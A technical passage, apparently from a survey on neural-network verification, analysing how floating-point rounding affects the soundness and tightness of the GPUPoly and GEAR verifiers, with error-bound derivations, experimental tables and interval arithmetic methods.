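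JET has difficulty with larger networks partly because it breaks every operation into constraints on three variables, so a neuron with 500 inputs needs about 1,000 constraints, each with its own intermediate result. Plain intervals also don't capture the dependencies that back-substitution uses, so JET has to split the input box many times to make up for the loose bounds. Tsao and Talbot plan to replace the intervals with a representation that tracks relations between neurons, which would bring JET closer to GPUPoly.

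## GPUPoly measured in single and double precision

In 2026, Murray ran GPUPoly on more than 165,000 images to measure how many certificates it loses through its handling of rounding. In double precision, GPUPoly lost no certificates by allowing for the network's rounding. In single precision, it lost nearly all its certificates on four of the five networks. The experiment is the main evidence on how much tightness a verifier loses by rounding outward in back-substitution.

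### Five networks and four configurations

The networks are fully connected ReLU classifiers for small images from MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), and EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters to the digits. EMNIST's ByClass version has 62 classes, and its Balanced version has 47 because it merges letters whose capital and small forms look alike.

| Network | Hidden layers | Test images | Accuracy (%) | Radius of the box |
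|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 of 128 neurons | 10,000 | 98.40 | 0.0107 |
| Fashion MNIST | 1 of 256, then 11 of 128 | 10,000 | 89.10 | 0.00892 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 512, 1 of 256, then 6 of 128 | 10,000 | 57.74 | 0.00254 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 1 of 512, 1 of 256, then 6 of 128 | 116,323 | 83.07 | 0.0107 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 8 of 512 | 18,800 | 83.59 | 0.0107 |

All five networks come from "globally robust" training, which limits how fast the outputs can change with the input. This suits the other certifier in Murray's comparison, which measures changes to an image by Euclidean distance. GPUPoly works on a box instead, so Murray divided each Euclidean radius by the square root of the number of inputs, which gives 0.3/√784 ≈ 0.0107 for MNIST. The box fits inside the original Euclidean ball, so GPUPoly's task is slightly easier than the other certifier's. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255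 steps, so the box's radius is less than three steps of brightness for MNIST and less than one for CIFAR-10.

Murray ran GPUPoly through ERAN on an NVIDIA A10 GPU in four configurations.

**Level 3** is GPUPoly as ERAN ships it, with the analysis in double precision.

**Level 4** uses single precision for the whole analysis, including the weights and input boxes. The weights lost no precision, because the networks were already stored in that format. Murray rounded the ends of each box inward, so the boxes to verify at level 4 were very slightly smaller.

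**The patched build** keeps the analysis in double precision but makes an allowance for a network that runs in single precision. Murray replaced GPUPoly's usual one-ulp step on each product p with

p ± (2^-24·|p| + 2^-149)

The first term is the largest error that single-precision hardware can introduce when it rounds p to nearest, and the second covers underflow. The rest of the analysis is the same as in level 3.

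**The build with no allowance** uses the same patch with both constants set to zero. It still rounds additions outward in double precision, but it rounds products to nearest without widening them afterward, so it is useful for measurement but not strictly sound. Murray uses its results as the ceiling, meaning what GPUPoly's linear relaxation could certify in real arithmetic.

### Verified robust accuracy

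The table gives the verified robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and GPUPoly certifies. The last column shows how much of level 3's accuracy the patched build keeps.

| Network | Level 3 | Patched build | Level 4 | Kept by patched build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 | 99.6 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 | 35.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 7.3 |
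| EMNIST-ByClass | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 | 70.0 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 1.3 |

Level 3 and the build with no allowance gave the same verdict on every image. Murray also built the patch with double-precision constants, 2^-53 and 2^-1074, and every verdict matched level 3. This is a good check that the patch changes only the size of the allowance.

Level 4 certified 9,046 images on MNIST, but only two out of 10,000 on Fashion MNIST, two on CIFAR-10 and none of the 18,800 on EMNIST-Balanced. The MNIST result shows that the single-precision code works, so the failures on the other networks need an explanation specific to them.

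The patched build certified every image that level 4 certified, and the build with no allowance certified every image that the patched build did. This is expected if wider intervals cause the losses. If a programming error caused them, level 4 would probably have certified at least a few images that the others missed.

Murray also tried the patch with half-precision constants, which are much larger, and it certified no images. Before attempting to certify an image, ERAN runs the analysis on the unchanged image to check that the network classifies it correctly. With the half-precision allowance, this check failed for every image on three of the networks and succeeded for four images on Fashion MNIST and 6,244 on MNIST. Since the check involves no perturbation, the rounding allowance alone made the ranges of the class scores overlap.

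### How the intervals outgrow the margin

How fast the intervals widen from layer to layer follows from a formula that Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, derived for a different purpose. They were studying why interval bounds explode at the start of training. If the weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, and each ReLU halves the width on average, one layer multiplies the average width by

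(n/2)·(average size of a weight)

where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. For weights spread evenly between −1/√n and 1/√n, the factor is √n/4, or about 45 for the largest layer in their experiments, which has 32,768 inputs.

Shi and colleagues propagate intervals for neurons forward through the network. The same factor applies to coefficient intervals in back-substitution if half of the ReLUs are switched off, because their neurons then no longer contribute to the bound.

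A hypothetical network shaped like the MNIST one has 128 neurons per layer, half of them switched off, and weights of about 1/8 with random signs. If the coefficients start at about 1, each new coefficient is a sum of 64 terms of about 1/8 in size, which mostly cancel and leave about √64/8 = 1. The coefficients therefore stay about the same size from layer to layer, but their interval widths add up instead of cancelling, so each layer multiplies the widths by about 64/8 = 8.

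Each matrix product also adds new width from rounding. In level 4, there are three sources:

- Moving the 64 nonzero products outward adds about 2·10^-6.
- Rounding the 64 additions outward adds about 4·10^-6.
- The 64 zero terms, which also move both ends of the total by an ulp, add about 8·10^-6.

The total is about 1.4·10^-5 per matrix product. In level 3, the same sources add 1/2^29 as much. The patched build adds about 10^-6, nearly all of it from the allowance on the nonzero products. The next table shows how the width of a typical coefficient changes.

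| Matrix products so far | Level 3 | Patched build | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3·10^-14 | 0.000001 | 0.000014 |
| 3 | 2·10^-12 | 0.00007 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 10^-10 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 8·10^-9 | 0.3 | 4 |

After seven products, the level 4 intervals are about 4 wide, around coefficients of about 1. Most of them contain zero, so the verifier can no longer determine which ReLU line to use. The level 3 intervals are still narrower than one part in a hundred million.

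Even much narrower intervals can make certification fail, because the verifier multiplies them by whole pixel values. At concretization, a perturbation of ε lowers the bound by ε·|a| for each input with coefficient a. If rounding has made the coefficient uncertain by h in either direction, the bound drops by a further h·|x|, where x is the whole pixel value and not just the change to it. With ε = 0.0107, a coefficient of 1 and a white pixel (x = 1), the perturbation lowers the bound by 0.0107. Level 4's uncertainty after five products is about 0.03, so rounding lowers the bound about three times as much as the perturbation does. In the patched build, rounding lowers it about a quarter as much as the perturbation does.

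This may explain part of the difference between CIFAR-10 and EMNIST-ByClass. The two networks have the same hidden layers, but the patched build kept 7.3% of level 3's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70.0% on EMNIST-ByClass. The CIFAR-10 radius is about a quarter as large, so the same coefficient error matters more. CIFAR-10's photographs also have fewer black pixels, where x is zero and the coefficient error has no effect. Murray found a similar pattern in the other certifier, whose rounding losses rose with the size of the input relative to the radius. That ratio is 35 for EMNIST-ByClass and 207 for CIFAR-10. The networks' weights also differ, so the radius and the pixels may not fully explain the difference in GPUPoly's results.

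Training the network to have smaller weights wouldn't solve the problem. Halving every weight halves the growth of the widths, but it also halves the coefficients, so the widths still grow eightfold relative to them. With random signs, this relative growth depends on the number of nonzero terms in each sum. In layers of 512 neurons with half switched off, it is √256 = 16 per layer instead of 8, a 128-fold difference over seven layers. The patched build lost the largest share of its certificates on EMNIST-Balanced, the widest network.

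Trained networks are less regular than this example. The example would predict that level 4 fails almost completely on the MNIST network, which has eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, but level 4 reached 90.46%. The weights of a trained network don't have random signs, and more than half of its ReLUs may be switched off for a given image. However, one of Murray's measurements suggests that the growth factor is realistic. Simple formulas that ignore the signs of the weights overestimate, by a factor of 4 to 16, how much a hidden layer can stretch a vector. The widths ignore signs too, so these figures roughly indicate how much faster the widths can grow than the coefficients.

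GPUPoly also has some protection against intervals that become too wide. According to Müller and colleagues, back-substitution computes a candidate bound at every layer back to the input and keeps the best one. If rounding makes the coefficient intervals too wide after six layers, the verifier can still use the bound it found after three. That bound is valid but usually looser than accurate back-substitution to the input would give, because it misses cancellation in earlier layers. For a hidden neuron, it also produces a looser ReLU line, which loosens the bounds in all later layers.

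### The verifier's rounding or the network's?

GPUPoly allows for rounding errors both in its own computation and in the network's. A user who needs a guarantee only about the real-number network doesn't need the second allowance, so it would be useful to know how many certificates are lost to each. Murray's configurations show this only partly.

In double precision, removing the allowance for the network's rounding changed no verdict on 165,123 images. The experiment doesn't directly measure the loss from the verifier's own outward rounding, because both builds round their additions outward. But in the example above, removing the allowance also removes most of the width, including all the width from zero terms. Since removing it changed no verdict, the remaining width probably had little or no effect.

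For single precision, the loss from level 3 to level 4 divides into two steps, given here in percentage points of verified robust accuracy.

| Network | From level 3 to the patched build | From the patched build to level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.36 | 6.27 |
| Fashion MNIST | 31.94 | 17.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.26 | 2.98 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 22.33 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 53.85 | 0.69 |

The middle column shows the loss from accounting for the network's rounding of products. For this column, the verifier still computes in double precision, so its own rounding adds almost nothing to the loss.

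The last column combines three effects that these configurations cannot separate. Level 4 computes in single precision, so its own rounding errors are much larger. Its additions round outward in single precision, which covers the network's additions as well as the verifier's. It also moves each product by a full single-precision ulp, which is between one and two times the patched build's allowance. The patched build had left few certificates to lose on CIFAR-10 and EMNIST-Balanced, so the small figures for those networks don't show that the effects are weak there.

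The measurements omit a single-precision analysis that covers only its own rounding, although it would have been especially informative. As the previous section described, this can be done with two directed fused multiply-adds per coefficient. In the 128-neuron example, they would add about 4·10^-6 of width per matrix product, compared with 10^-6 in the patched build and 1.4·10^-5 in level 4. Such a verifier would therefore probably certify fewer images than the patched build and more than level 4. If so, single-precision intervals are a poor choice for deep, fully connected networks even when the guarantee concerns only the real-number network.

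A certifier can cover a network's single-precision execution without losing this much verified robust accuracy. Murray's own certifier bounds how far rounding can move the network's outputs and subtracts that amount from the difference between the class scores. On EMNIST-Balanced, this lowered its verified robust accuracy from 71.25% to 68.33%, while GPUPoly's patched build fell from 54.54% to 0.69%. On Fashion MNIST, the certifier's accuracy fell from 79.54% to 78.47%. On CIFAR-10, it fell much further, from 35.95% to 16.96%, although measurements from an extra double-precision run of the network raised the result to 27.52%.

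Murray attributes the difference to where the two tools account for rounding. GPUPoly widens every product inside the analysis, and later layers multiply that width. The certifier's error also grows from layer to layer, but roughly in line with how much each layer can stretch a vector, which is much less than the sum of its absolute weights suggests. The comparison isn't neutral, since the training method was designed for certifiers of this kind, but it does show that much of GPUPoly's loss comes from how it accounts for rounding and not from the network's actual rounding errors.

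### Running times

Murray reports the mean time per image for level 3 and the patched build.

| Network | Level 3 (ms) | Patched build (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 104 | 92 |
| Fashion MNIST | 231 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 195 | 172 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 163 | 142 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 631 | 547 |

The patched build is 12 to 13% faster, even though its wider intervals should create more work by leaving fewer neurons eligible for early termination. The patch changes only the outward step, so the build is probably faster because `nextafter` takes longer than the directed multiplication and additions that replace it. If so, the outward step alone accounts for a noticeable part of GPUPoly's running time.

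Like the 2021 results, these times don't show how much outward rounding slows GPUPoly overall, because both builds use intervals and directed additions throughout. Murray gives no times for level 4. Single precision could be considerably faster on an A10, which has little double-precision hardware, but the speed is of little use on networks where the single-precision build certifies almost nothing.

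The running times also depend on more than arithmetic. Without early termination, back-substitution through all the hidden layers takes about 8.5 billion multiply-adds for EMNIST-Balanced and 0.27 billion for MNIST. The EMNIST-Balanced network needs over 30 times as much arithmetic but takes only six times as long. For the smaller networks, fixed overheads such as starting GPU programs and moving data probably take up much of the time, so faster multiply-adds would save little time.

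### Other networks and a sound single-precision build

All five networks are fully connected and had the same kind of training. Convolutional networks may lose fewer certificates in single precision because GPUPoly's sums for them have fewer terms, and networks trained with DiffAI may lose fewer because of early termination. Murray tested neither kind, so the experiment doesn't show how level 4 would perform on the large residual networks that GPUPoly is best known for.

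Müller and colleagues did not state the precision they used for one of their 2021 results, in which GPUPoly certified most of the images on a 6×500 MNIST network. That network is similar in shape to the EMNIST-Balanced one, on which level 4 certified nothing. This suggests that the 2021 run used double precision, although the two networks were trained differently and the older one has fewer layers.

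The patched build is not a sound verifier for single-precision execution, and Murray doesn't present it as one. A single-precision addition can have a relative error of 2^-24, but the build allows for only about 2^-53. It also doesn't account for rounding the input image to single precision. Both omissions favour GPUPoly, so correcting them within the same method would certify no more images than the patched build did, and probably fewer.

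## GEAR: error margins on ordinary double-precision sums

GPUPoly's intervals widen at every layer, and in single precision they often become too wide to certify anything. GEAR avoids intervals by computing CROWN bounds on a GPU in ordinary double precision and subtracting error margins from them.

### Global optimization with CROWN bounds

Zhou and colleagues, from the group behind α,β-CROWN, built GEAR on a modified version of auto_LiRPA to solve optimization problems rather than verify networks. GEAR takes an objective function, a list of constraints and a box, and the functions may contain products, quotients, powers, logarithms and sines. It searches the box for the point that satisfies the constraints and has the smallest objective value. It also computes a lower bound on that value and stops when the relative gap between the two is at most 10^-4.

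Like α,β-CROWN, GEAR uses branch-and-bound, but it discards a part of the box once that part's lower bound reaches the value of the best point found so far. If rounding has pushed the lower bound too high, GEAR may discard the part that contains the true minimum.

GEAR solved 421 of 505 test problems with a limit of 180 seconds per problem. Gurobi, the best of the six established solvers compared, solved 401. GEAR solved none of the 26 problems with more than 1,000 variables. An error of 10^-12 matters less here than in a verifier, because GEAR's result already has a tolerance of 10^-4, while a verifier compares its bound with exactly zero.

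### From one rounding to a whole sum

Under the usual error model, each operation returns its exact result times 1 + δ, with |δ| ≤ u. For three products added from left to right, the computed sum is

((a₁b₁(1 + δ₁) + a₂b₂(1 + δ₂))·(1 + δ₃) + a₃b₃(1 + δ₄))·(1 + δ₅)

When this is multiplied out, a₁b₁ has three of these factors, one from its own multiplication and two from additions, while a₃b₃ has only two. With n products, each goes through one multiplication and at most n − 1 additions, whatever the order, so it has at most n factors. Multiplied together, these factors lie between (1 − u)^n and (1 + u)^n, so they change the product by at most a fraction (1 + u)^n − 1.

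A simpler expression follows from two inequalities:

(1 + u)^n ≤ 1/(1 − u)^n ≤ 1/(1 − nu)

The left one holds because (1 + u)(1 − u) is less than 1, and the right one because (1 − u)^n is at least 1 − nu. Subtracting 1 gives γₙ = nu/(1 − nu), and adding up the errors of all the products gives

|computed − exact| ≤ γₙ·Σᵢ|aᵢbᵢ|

Shi uses this limit to test GPU programs. A fused multiply-add rounds less often, so the limit still holds. The derivation requires nu < 1, which is a real restriction in half precision. The table gives the values for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image.

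| Precision | nu | γₙ |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.5 | No limit |
| Single | 0.00018 | 1.8·10^-4 |
| Double | 3.4·10^-13 | 3.4·10^-13 |

Jeannerod and Rump proved in *Improved error bounds for inner products in floating-point arithmetic* (2013) that nu can replace γₙ for any n and any order of summation, if the arithmetic rounds to nearest. In half precision, the error limit for the image is then 1.5·Σᵢ|aᵢbᵢ|, which is valid but useless because the exact sum always lies between −Σᵢ|aᵢbᵢ| and Σᵢ|aᵢbᵢ|.

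Both versions also assume that no product underflows. Jeannerod and Rump give an example in which the factors are so small that every product rounds to zero, so the computed sum is zero and the error equals the exact sum. Adding half the smallest positive double-precision number to the margin for each product covers this error, apart from a tiny allowance for later roundings. Additions need no such term, because a sum small enough to underflow is always exact.

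A known summation order can make the limit much smaller. The textbook *Fundamentals of Computing* (2024) shows that computing a sum in two halves nearly halves the limit. With 48 blocks of 64 products, each product goes through at most 64 roundings inside its block and 47 more when the program adds the blocks, so the factor falls from 3,072 to 111. Adding in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on reduces it to 13, which gives a useful limit even in half precision, about 0.6% of Σᵢ|aᵢbᵢ|. GPU libraries often add in blocks but don't guarantee an order, so a verifier that calls them has to use n as the factor.

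### A margin and an interval for the same sum

For a single dot product of n pairs of ordinary numbers, an error margin and directed rounding take similar amounts of arithmetic. The margin requires a second dot product, Σᵢ|aᵢ|·|bᵢ|, for a total of 2n multiply-adds. Directed rounding also takes 2n, because it computes the sum once rounding downward and once rounding upward. If a verifier needs only the lower bound, it can skip the upward sum, which reduces directed rounding to n multiply-adds. However, the margin method can use the GPU's standard libraries, while directed rounding requires custom code.

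The margin is usually much wider. The next table compares the widths of the resulting intervals for 3,072 products of size about 1 in single precision. The directed sums use fused multiply-adds.

| Signs of the products | Directed rounding | Error margin |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 0.008 | 1.1 |
| All positive ones first, then as many negative ones | about 0.2 | 1.1 |
| All positive | about 0.4 | 1.1 |

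Directed rounding loses at most one ulp of the current running total in each direction per step. If the signs are random, the running total and its ulps stay small. The margin, by contrast, depends only on the sum of absolute values, which is 3,072 in all three cases, and is calculated as if every rounding went the same way. With random signs and rounding to nearest, the actual error would typically be around 0.00005.

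In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how conservative such limits are on real models. TAO is a protocol for checking that a rented GPU ran the promised network. The team ran the same PyTorch operations on four types of GPU and compared the results. For transformers, the differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case limits.

The limits can still be large enough to matter when a network has many layers. In another experiment, on networks running in single precision, Yao and colleagues let an attacker change the result of every operation by up to its worst-case limit. For BERT-large, a language model, the attacker obtained a chosen wrong class in 15% to 59% of attempts, depending on how far behind that class's score was. For ResNet-152, an image classifier, the attacker never succeeded. A verifier that allowed for the worst case in every operation would have to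 reject the cases in which the attack succeeded, even though real rounding errors would almost never combine that way.

Double precision largely removes the problem by dividing both columns of the table by 2^29, which leaves the margin about 2·10^-9 wide. For nearly every certificate, an uncertainty of 10^-9 works as well as one of 10^-11, so GEAR can use the looser method. The drawback is speed, since Zhou and colleagues ran GEAR on an RTX 5090, whose peak double-precision rate is 1/64 of its single-precision rate.

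Tsao and Talbot name IBEX and RealPaver, two established constraint solvers that instead compute with intervals and round each endpoint outward.

### The margin for a linear bound over a box

To turn a linear bound a·x + b into a number, GEAR describes the box by its centre cᵢ and half-width rᵢ in each coordinate:

minimum = b + Σᵢ aᵢ·cᵢ − Σᵢ |aᵢ|·rᵢ

From the computed value it subtracts

(n + 4)·u·(Σᵢ |aᵢ|·(|cᵢ| + rᵢ) + |b|)

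and rounds the result down. Zhou and colleagues give this formula for the moment after a split, when each half of a box gets its first lower bound from the linear bound of the whole. The formula requires that nothing overflows, that a separate allowance covers underflow, and that

2·(n + 4)²·u ≤ 1

Both the 4 and the condition come from counting roundings. Each product incurs one rounding from its multiplication and up to n − 1 from additions. Combining the two sums, adding b, and computing the centre or half-width can add three more, for a total of up to n + 3. The error is therefore at most γₙ₊₃ times the exact sum of absolute values.

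The margin is itself computed in floating point, so rounding may make it too small. Its terms are all positive and can't cancel, so its relative error stays near nu. *Mechanizing Olver's Error Arithmetic* (2025) gives a machine-checked proof of such a limit, nu/(1 − (n + 1)u), for dot products whose terms are all positive.

Using n + 4 instead of n + 3 leaves a spare u to cover the difference between γₙ₊₃ and (n + 3)u and any shortfall in the computed margin, both of which the simple count omits. Each is at most about (n + 4)²·u², so the spare u covers both if the condition 2·(n + 4)²·u² ≤ u holds.

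In double precision, the condition holds up to about 67 million inputs. In single precision, it requires (n + 4)² ≤ 2^23, so it fails above n = 2,892. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so a single-precision verifier that used GEAR's formula would have an unproved margin for ordinary colour images. The shortfall at that size is tiny, and by the same count a factor of n + 5 would cover it. In half precision, the condition fails above 28 inputs.

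The margin loosens the bound only slightly in double precision. Suppose the 3,072 coefficients have an average size of 0.01, the pixels are around 0.5, b is close to zero and the radius is 2/255. The perturbation then lowers the bound by 0.24, and the margin lowers it by another 5·10^-12. In single precision, a margin of this form would lower it by about 0.003, roughly 1% of the perturbation's effect.

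The formula protects only the concretization. It assumes that a and b already describe a valid linear bound. The network with one neuron per layer from the section on α,β-CROWN shows what happens when they don't:

f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x + 2^24) − 1) − 2^24

On [0.5, 0.75], single-precision back-substitution gives a = 1 and b = 0, although b should be −1. The margin is 5·2^-24·0.75, about 2·10^-7, so the computed lower bound stays at nearly 0.5 and the false certificate remains. The large biases have cancelled, so |b| no longer reflects their size.

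The bias sum therefore needs its own margin, based on the absolute values of all its terms. Jeannerod and Rump's error limit for adding three numbers is 2u times the sum of their absolute values. That limit is about 4 here, and subtracting 4 gives a lower bound of −3.5, which is loose but valid. GEAR adds margins to both the final inner products and the bias sums.

### Fast solvers propose, a careful routine certifies

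Because GEAR has to satisfy constraints, the minimum of the objective over the whole box is often too low a bound. GEAR improves it by combining the linear bound on the objective, p·x + q, with linear constraints Gx ≤ h. Some are constraints of the original problem, and others are CROWN bounds on its nonlinear constraints. For any multipliers y ≥ 0 and any x that satisfies the constraints,

p·x + q ≥ p·x + q + y·(Gx − h) = r·x + q − h·y, where r = p + Gᵀy

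The inequality holds because every entry of Gx − h is zero or negative and every multiplier is non-negative, so the added term can't be positive. What remains is a linear function, whose minimum over the box has the usual form:

bound = q − h·y + Σⱼ min(rⱼ·lowⱼ, rⱼ·highⱼ)

This property is called weak duality. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, even if they don't give the best one, so the validity of GEAR's bound doesn't depend on whether the program that found them is correct.

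Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of minimizing x on [0, 1] subject to x ≥ 1/2. The formula becomes y/2 + min(0, 1 − y), which gives the exact answer, 0.5, at y = 1. If an inexact solver returned y = 0.9 or y = 1.1, either value would give 0.45, a looser but still valid lower bound.

GEAR uses several fast methods to find multipliers:

- A short gradient search takes 20 steps for each box.
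- PDHG, a method for linear programs that relies on matrix-vector products and so suits a GPU, runs for 500 iterations.
- An ordinary linear-programming solver on the CPU handles the 16 boxes with the lowest bounds.

For PDHG and the CPU solver, a single routine then recomputes the bound from the multipliers with outward rounding. During PDHG, it runs every 50 iterations and keeps the best result. In one small example with a true minimum of −2, the box alone gives a lower bound of −5, the gradient search gives −3.551, and PDHG reaches −3.5, the best value the linear constraints allow, by its first check.

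The routine computes little beyond the vector r and two sums, and it applies the γ limit to each inner product. If the computed rⱼ can be off by up to e, the term min(rⱼ·lowⱼ, rⱼ·highⱼ) can be too high by at most e times the larger of |lowⱼ| and |highⱼ|. Subtracting that amount keeps the bound valid. The routine rounds down whenever it converts a result to lower precision.

The same approach can prove that a box contains no feasible point. GEAR requires multipliers y ≥ 0 for which y·(Gx − h) is positive everywhere in the box, rather than relying on a solver's report that the problem is infeasible. A feasible point would make this quantity zero or negative, so the box contains none. In Zhou and colleagues' example, two constraints can each be satisfied somewhere in a box, but not at the same point. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the minimum of y·(Gx − h) over the box is 0.045, so GEAR discards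 the box.

### Double-double arithmetic for close decisions

Sometimes the margin is larger than the distance between a computed bound and the threshold it has to reach. For example, if the computed bound is 3·10^-10 above the threshold and the margin is 10^-9, the exact bound could be on either side of the threshold. The routine then repeats the calculation in double-double arithmetic.

A double-double number is the unevaluated sum of two double-precision numbers, one holding the leading digits and the other the remainder. Together they give about 106 significant bits. The method works because the rounding error of a double-precision addition is itself a double-precision number, if nothing overflows, and a program can recover it exactly with ordinary operations:

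s = a + b

t = s − a

e = (a − (s − t)) + (b − t)

For a = 2^53 and b = 1, the rounded sum s is 2^53, t is 0 and e is 1. The pair (s, e) keeps the 1 that double precision loses, so 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 now gives 1. For a product with rounded value p, one fused multiply-add recovers the error by computing a·b − p.

Double-double sums still need a margin, but it is smaller by a factor of roughly 10^15 or more. They take about ten times as many operations as ordinary sums, so they make sense only for close decisions. They need no special GPU hardware, but the compiler must not simplify the formulas as if arithmetic were exact. In exact arithmetic e is always zero, so the compiler would remove the correction.

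### What a final pass for α,β-CROWN would recompute

α,β-CROWN could use the same division of labour. Its slopes α and multipliers β come from a gradient search, and any α between 0 and 1 and any β ≥ 0 give a valid bound in exact arithmetic. The tool could therefore keep its fast single-precision search and, before it issued a certificate, recompute the bound rigorously for the final α and β.

That pass would take more work than GEAR's routine. GEAR leaves the linear bounds fixed while it adjusts the multipliers, so certifying new multipliers takes only one matrix-vector product and a few sums. In α,β-CROWN, changing a slope changes the linear bound itself. A rigorous pass would have to recompute:

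- the ends of the input box, rounded outward;
- the bounds l and u of the hidden neurons, layer by layer from the input;
- the upper line of each ReLU, with the repaired intercept described earlier;
- the coefficients and the bias sum, with a margin for each;
- the concretization.

The intermediate bounds l and u are the largest part of this work. The pass can't skip them, because a margin on the final sum doesn't repair a relaxation built from invalid bounds. Zhou and colleagues warn about the same problem in *clipping*, where GEAR uses a linear constraint to cut away part of a box. If the correct constraint is x ≤ 0.5 and rounding turns it into x ≤ 0.4999, GEAR removes points it should keep. Every later bound then applies only to the smaller box, and subtracting an error at the end doesn't extend it to the removed points.

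Unlike in GPUPoly, the coefficients wouldn't have to become intervals. Zhou and colleagues state the general rule that a linear bound stays valid if the program lowers its constant by at least the largest error that the coefficients can cause anywhere in the region. For one neuron with output z, a coefficient error of at most e changes the bound by at most e times the largest possible |z|. The pass already has rigorous bounds on z, so it can subtract this amount from the constant and continue with ordinary numbers. Finding e for all the coefficients at once requires a margin on a whole matrix product, which the next section describes.

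The recomputed bounds may be slightly wider than those used in the search. If the search found l = 10^-9 and the rigorous value is −10^-9, a ReLU that seemed always active can no longer be treated as such. The pass must then use the two lines for an undetermined ReLU, with any α between 0 and 1.

Whether such a pass is practical depends on the GPU. Computing in double precision and adding a second product for each margin would take about 4 times as long as an ordinary single-precision pass on an H100, and 128 times as long on an RTX 5090, at peak arithmetic rates. The search before branching runs for 100 iterations by default. If each iteration recomputes all the intermediate bounds, the rigorous pass would add about 4% to the search time on the H100 but more than double it on the RTX 5090. After branching, every certified subproblem would also need a final pass. These passes would be much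 faster if the subproblems shared one set of rigorous intermediate bounds.

### Steps without a proved margin

GEAR is not rigorous from beginning to end. Zhou and colleagues describe their proofs as statements about exact arithmetic and list several calculations that they do in ordinary double precision without outward rounding:

- the relaxations of the individual operations, such as the lines that enclose a logarithm;
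- the bound from the 20-step gradient search;
- a bound that GEAR obtains by splitting the objective into separate terms and adding up their minima.

They also don't mention a margin for the coefficients that back-substitution computes, although they say that a rigorous implementation would need one.

The relaxations are the most important gap, because nearly all the other bounds depend on them. A line that touches a curve has no margin at the point of contact, so even a tiny rounding error can put it on the wrong side. Lowering or raising the intercept would fix this, as it does for ReLU. GEAR does something similar in one special case, where CROWN supplies only the slopes and a separate routine recomputes the intercepts in 50-digit interval arithmetic.

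The unrounded gradient search can also affect the result, because GEAR keeps the highest bound it finds for a box, and a value that rounding has pushed up can replace a rigorous one.

These gaps are unlikely to affect the benchmark results, because errors in double precision are normally many orders of magnitude smaller than the tolerance of 10^-4. GEAR also treats a lower bound as an error if it exceeds the value of a known feasible point by more than 10^-5. That check would catch a large mistake but could miss small ones, which could matter in a verifier that compares its bounds with zero.

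Zhou and colleagues don't report how much time the margins and the outward-rounded routine take. Their ablation study adds the solver's main components one group at a time, but rounding is not one of the groups. The margins on concretization probably take little time. Passing one linear bound back through a layer with 500 inputs and 500 outputs takes 250,000 multiply-adds, while a margin on a 500-term sum takes about 500. The time spent on double-double calculations is harder to estimate because it depends on how many decisions are close.

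In some places, instead of a proved margin, GEAR uses a small fixed amount that its developers expect to exceed the error.

| Quantity | Cushion |
|---|---|
| Limits in the linear constraints that replace nonlinear terms | 10^-12 times one plus the sum of the absolute values of the terms |
| Values of functions such as exp and sin | 10^-14 times the value |
| Smallest eigenvalue of a matrix of second derivatives | 10^-9 times one plus the size of the matrix |

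The cushion for the linear constraints has the same form as GEAR's proved margin, with 10^-12 in place of (n + 4)·u. In double precision, it exceeds the proved margin for sums of up to about 9,000 terms. It probably covers the rounding in most problems, but GEAR doesn't check this, and the cushion must also cover errors in the variables' ranges. The cushion for function values is at least 45 ulps, far more than the 2 ulps that NVIDIA found in its tests of double-precision sine.

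An error margin that ignores the size of the terms is much riskier. Suppose a verifier subtracted 10^-6 from every sum of 3,072 products. In double precision, this margin would exceed the proved limit on rounding error as long as the absolute values of the products added up to less than about 3 million. In single precision, they would have to add up to less than 0.0055, which is unrealistic for almost any network.

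GEAR uses a rigorous alternative for the eigenvalue in one family of problems. To show that the smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix A is at least about s, it computes an approximate factor L with L·Lᵀ ≈ A − s·I, where I is the identity matrix. The product L·Lᵀ never has a negative eigenvalue, however inaccurate L is. GEAR then uses outward rounding to compute an upper bound ρ on the size of the difference between A − s·I and L·Lᵀ. The smallest eigenvalue of A is therefore at least s − ρ. A less accurate L makes ρ larger, which weakens this bound but doesn't invalidate it.

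## Interval matrix products built from ordinary library calls

Müller and colleagues wrote their own matrix code for GPUPoly because the standard libraries have no interval operation. An older technique encloses a matrix product without custom code. It stores each interval as a centre and a radius, which turns the interval product into a few ordinary matrix products that a library can compute at full speed. The technique relies on switching the rounding direction on a CPU, but on a GPU it has to use an error margin instead. This margin is valid only if the library computes products in the way assumed when the margin was derived.

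### Centre and radius

Rump (1999), in *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic*, writes ⟨a, α⟩ for the interval of all numbers within α of a. A number in ⟨a, α⟩ has the form a + s with |s| ≤ α, and a number in ⟨b, β⟩ has the form b + t with |t| ≤ β. Their product is ab + at + sb + st, so

⟨a, α⟩·⟨b, β⟩ ⊆ ⟨ab, |a|β + α|b| + αβ⟩

The same formula works for whole matrices. If A and B hold the centres and R and S the radii, then

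⟨A, R⟩·⟨B, S⟩ ⊆ ⟨A·B, |A|·S + R·(|B| + S)⟩

where |A| is the matrix of absolute values. There are no minima, maxima or sign tests, only three matrix products and some additions.

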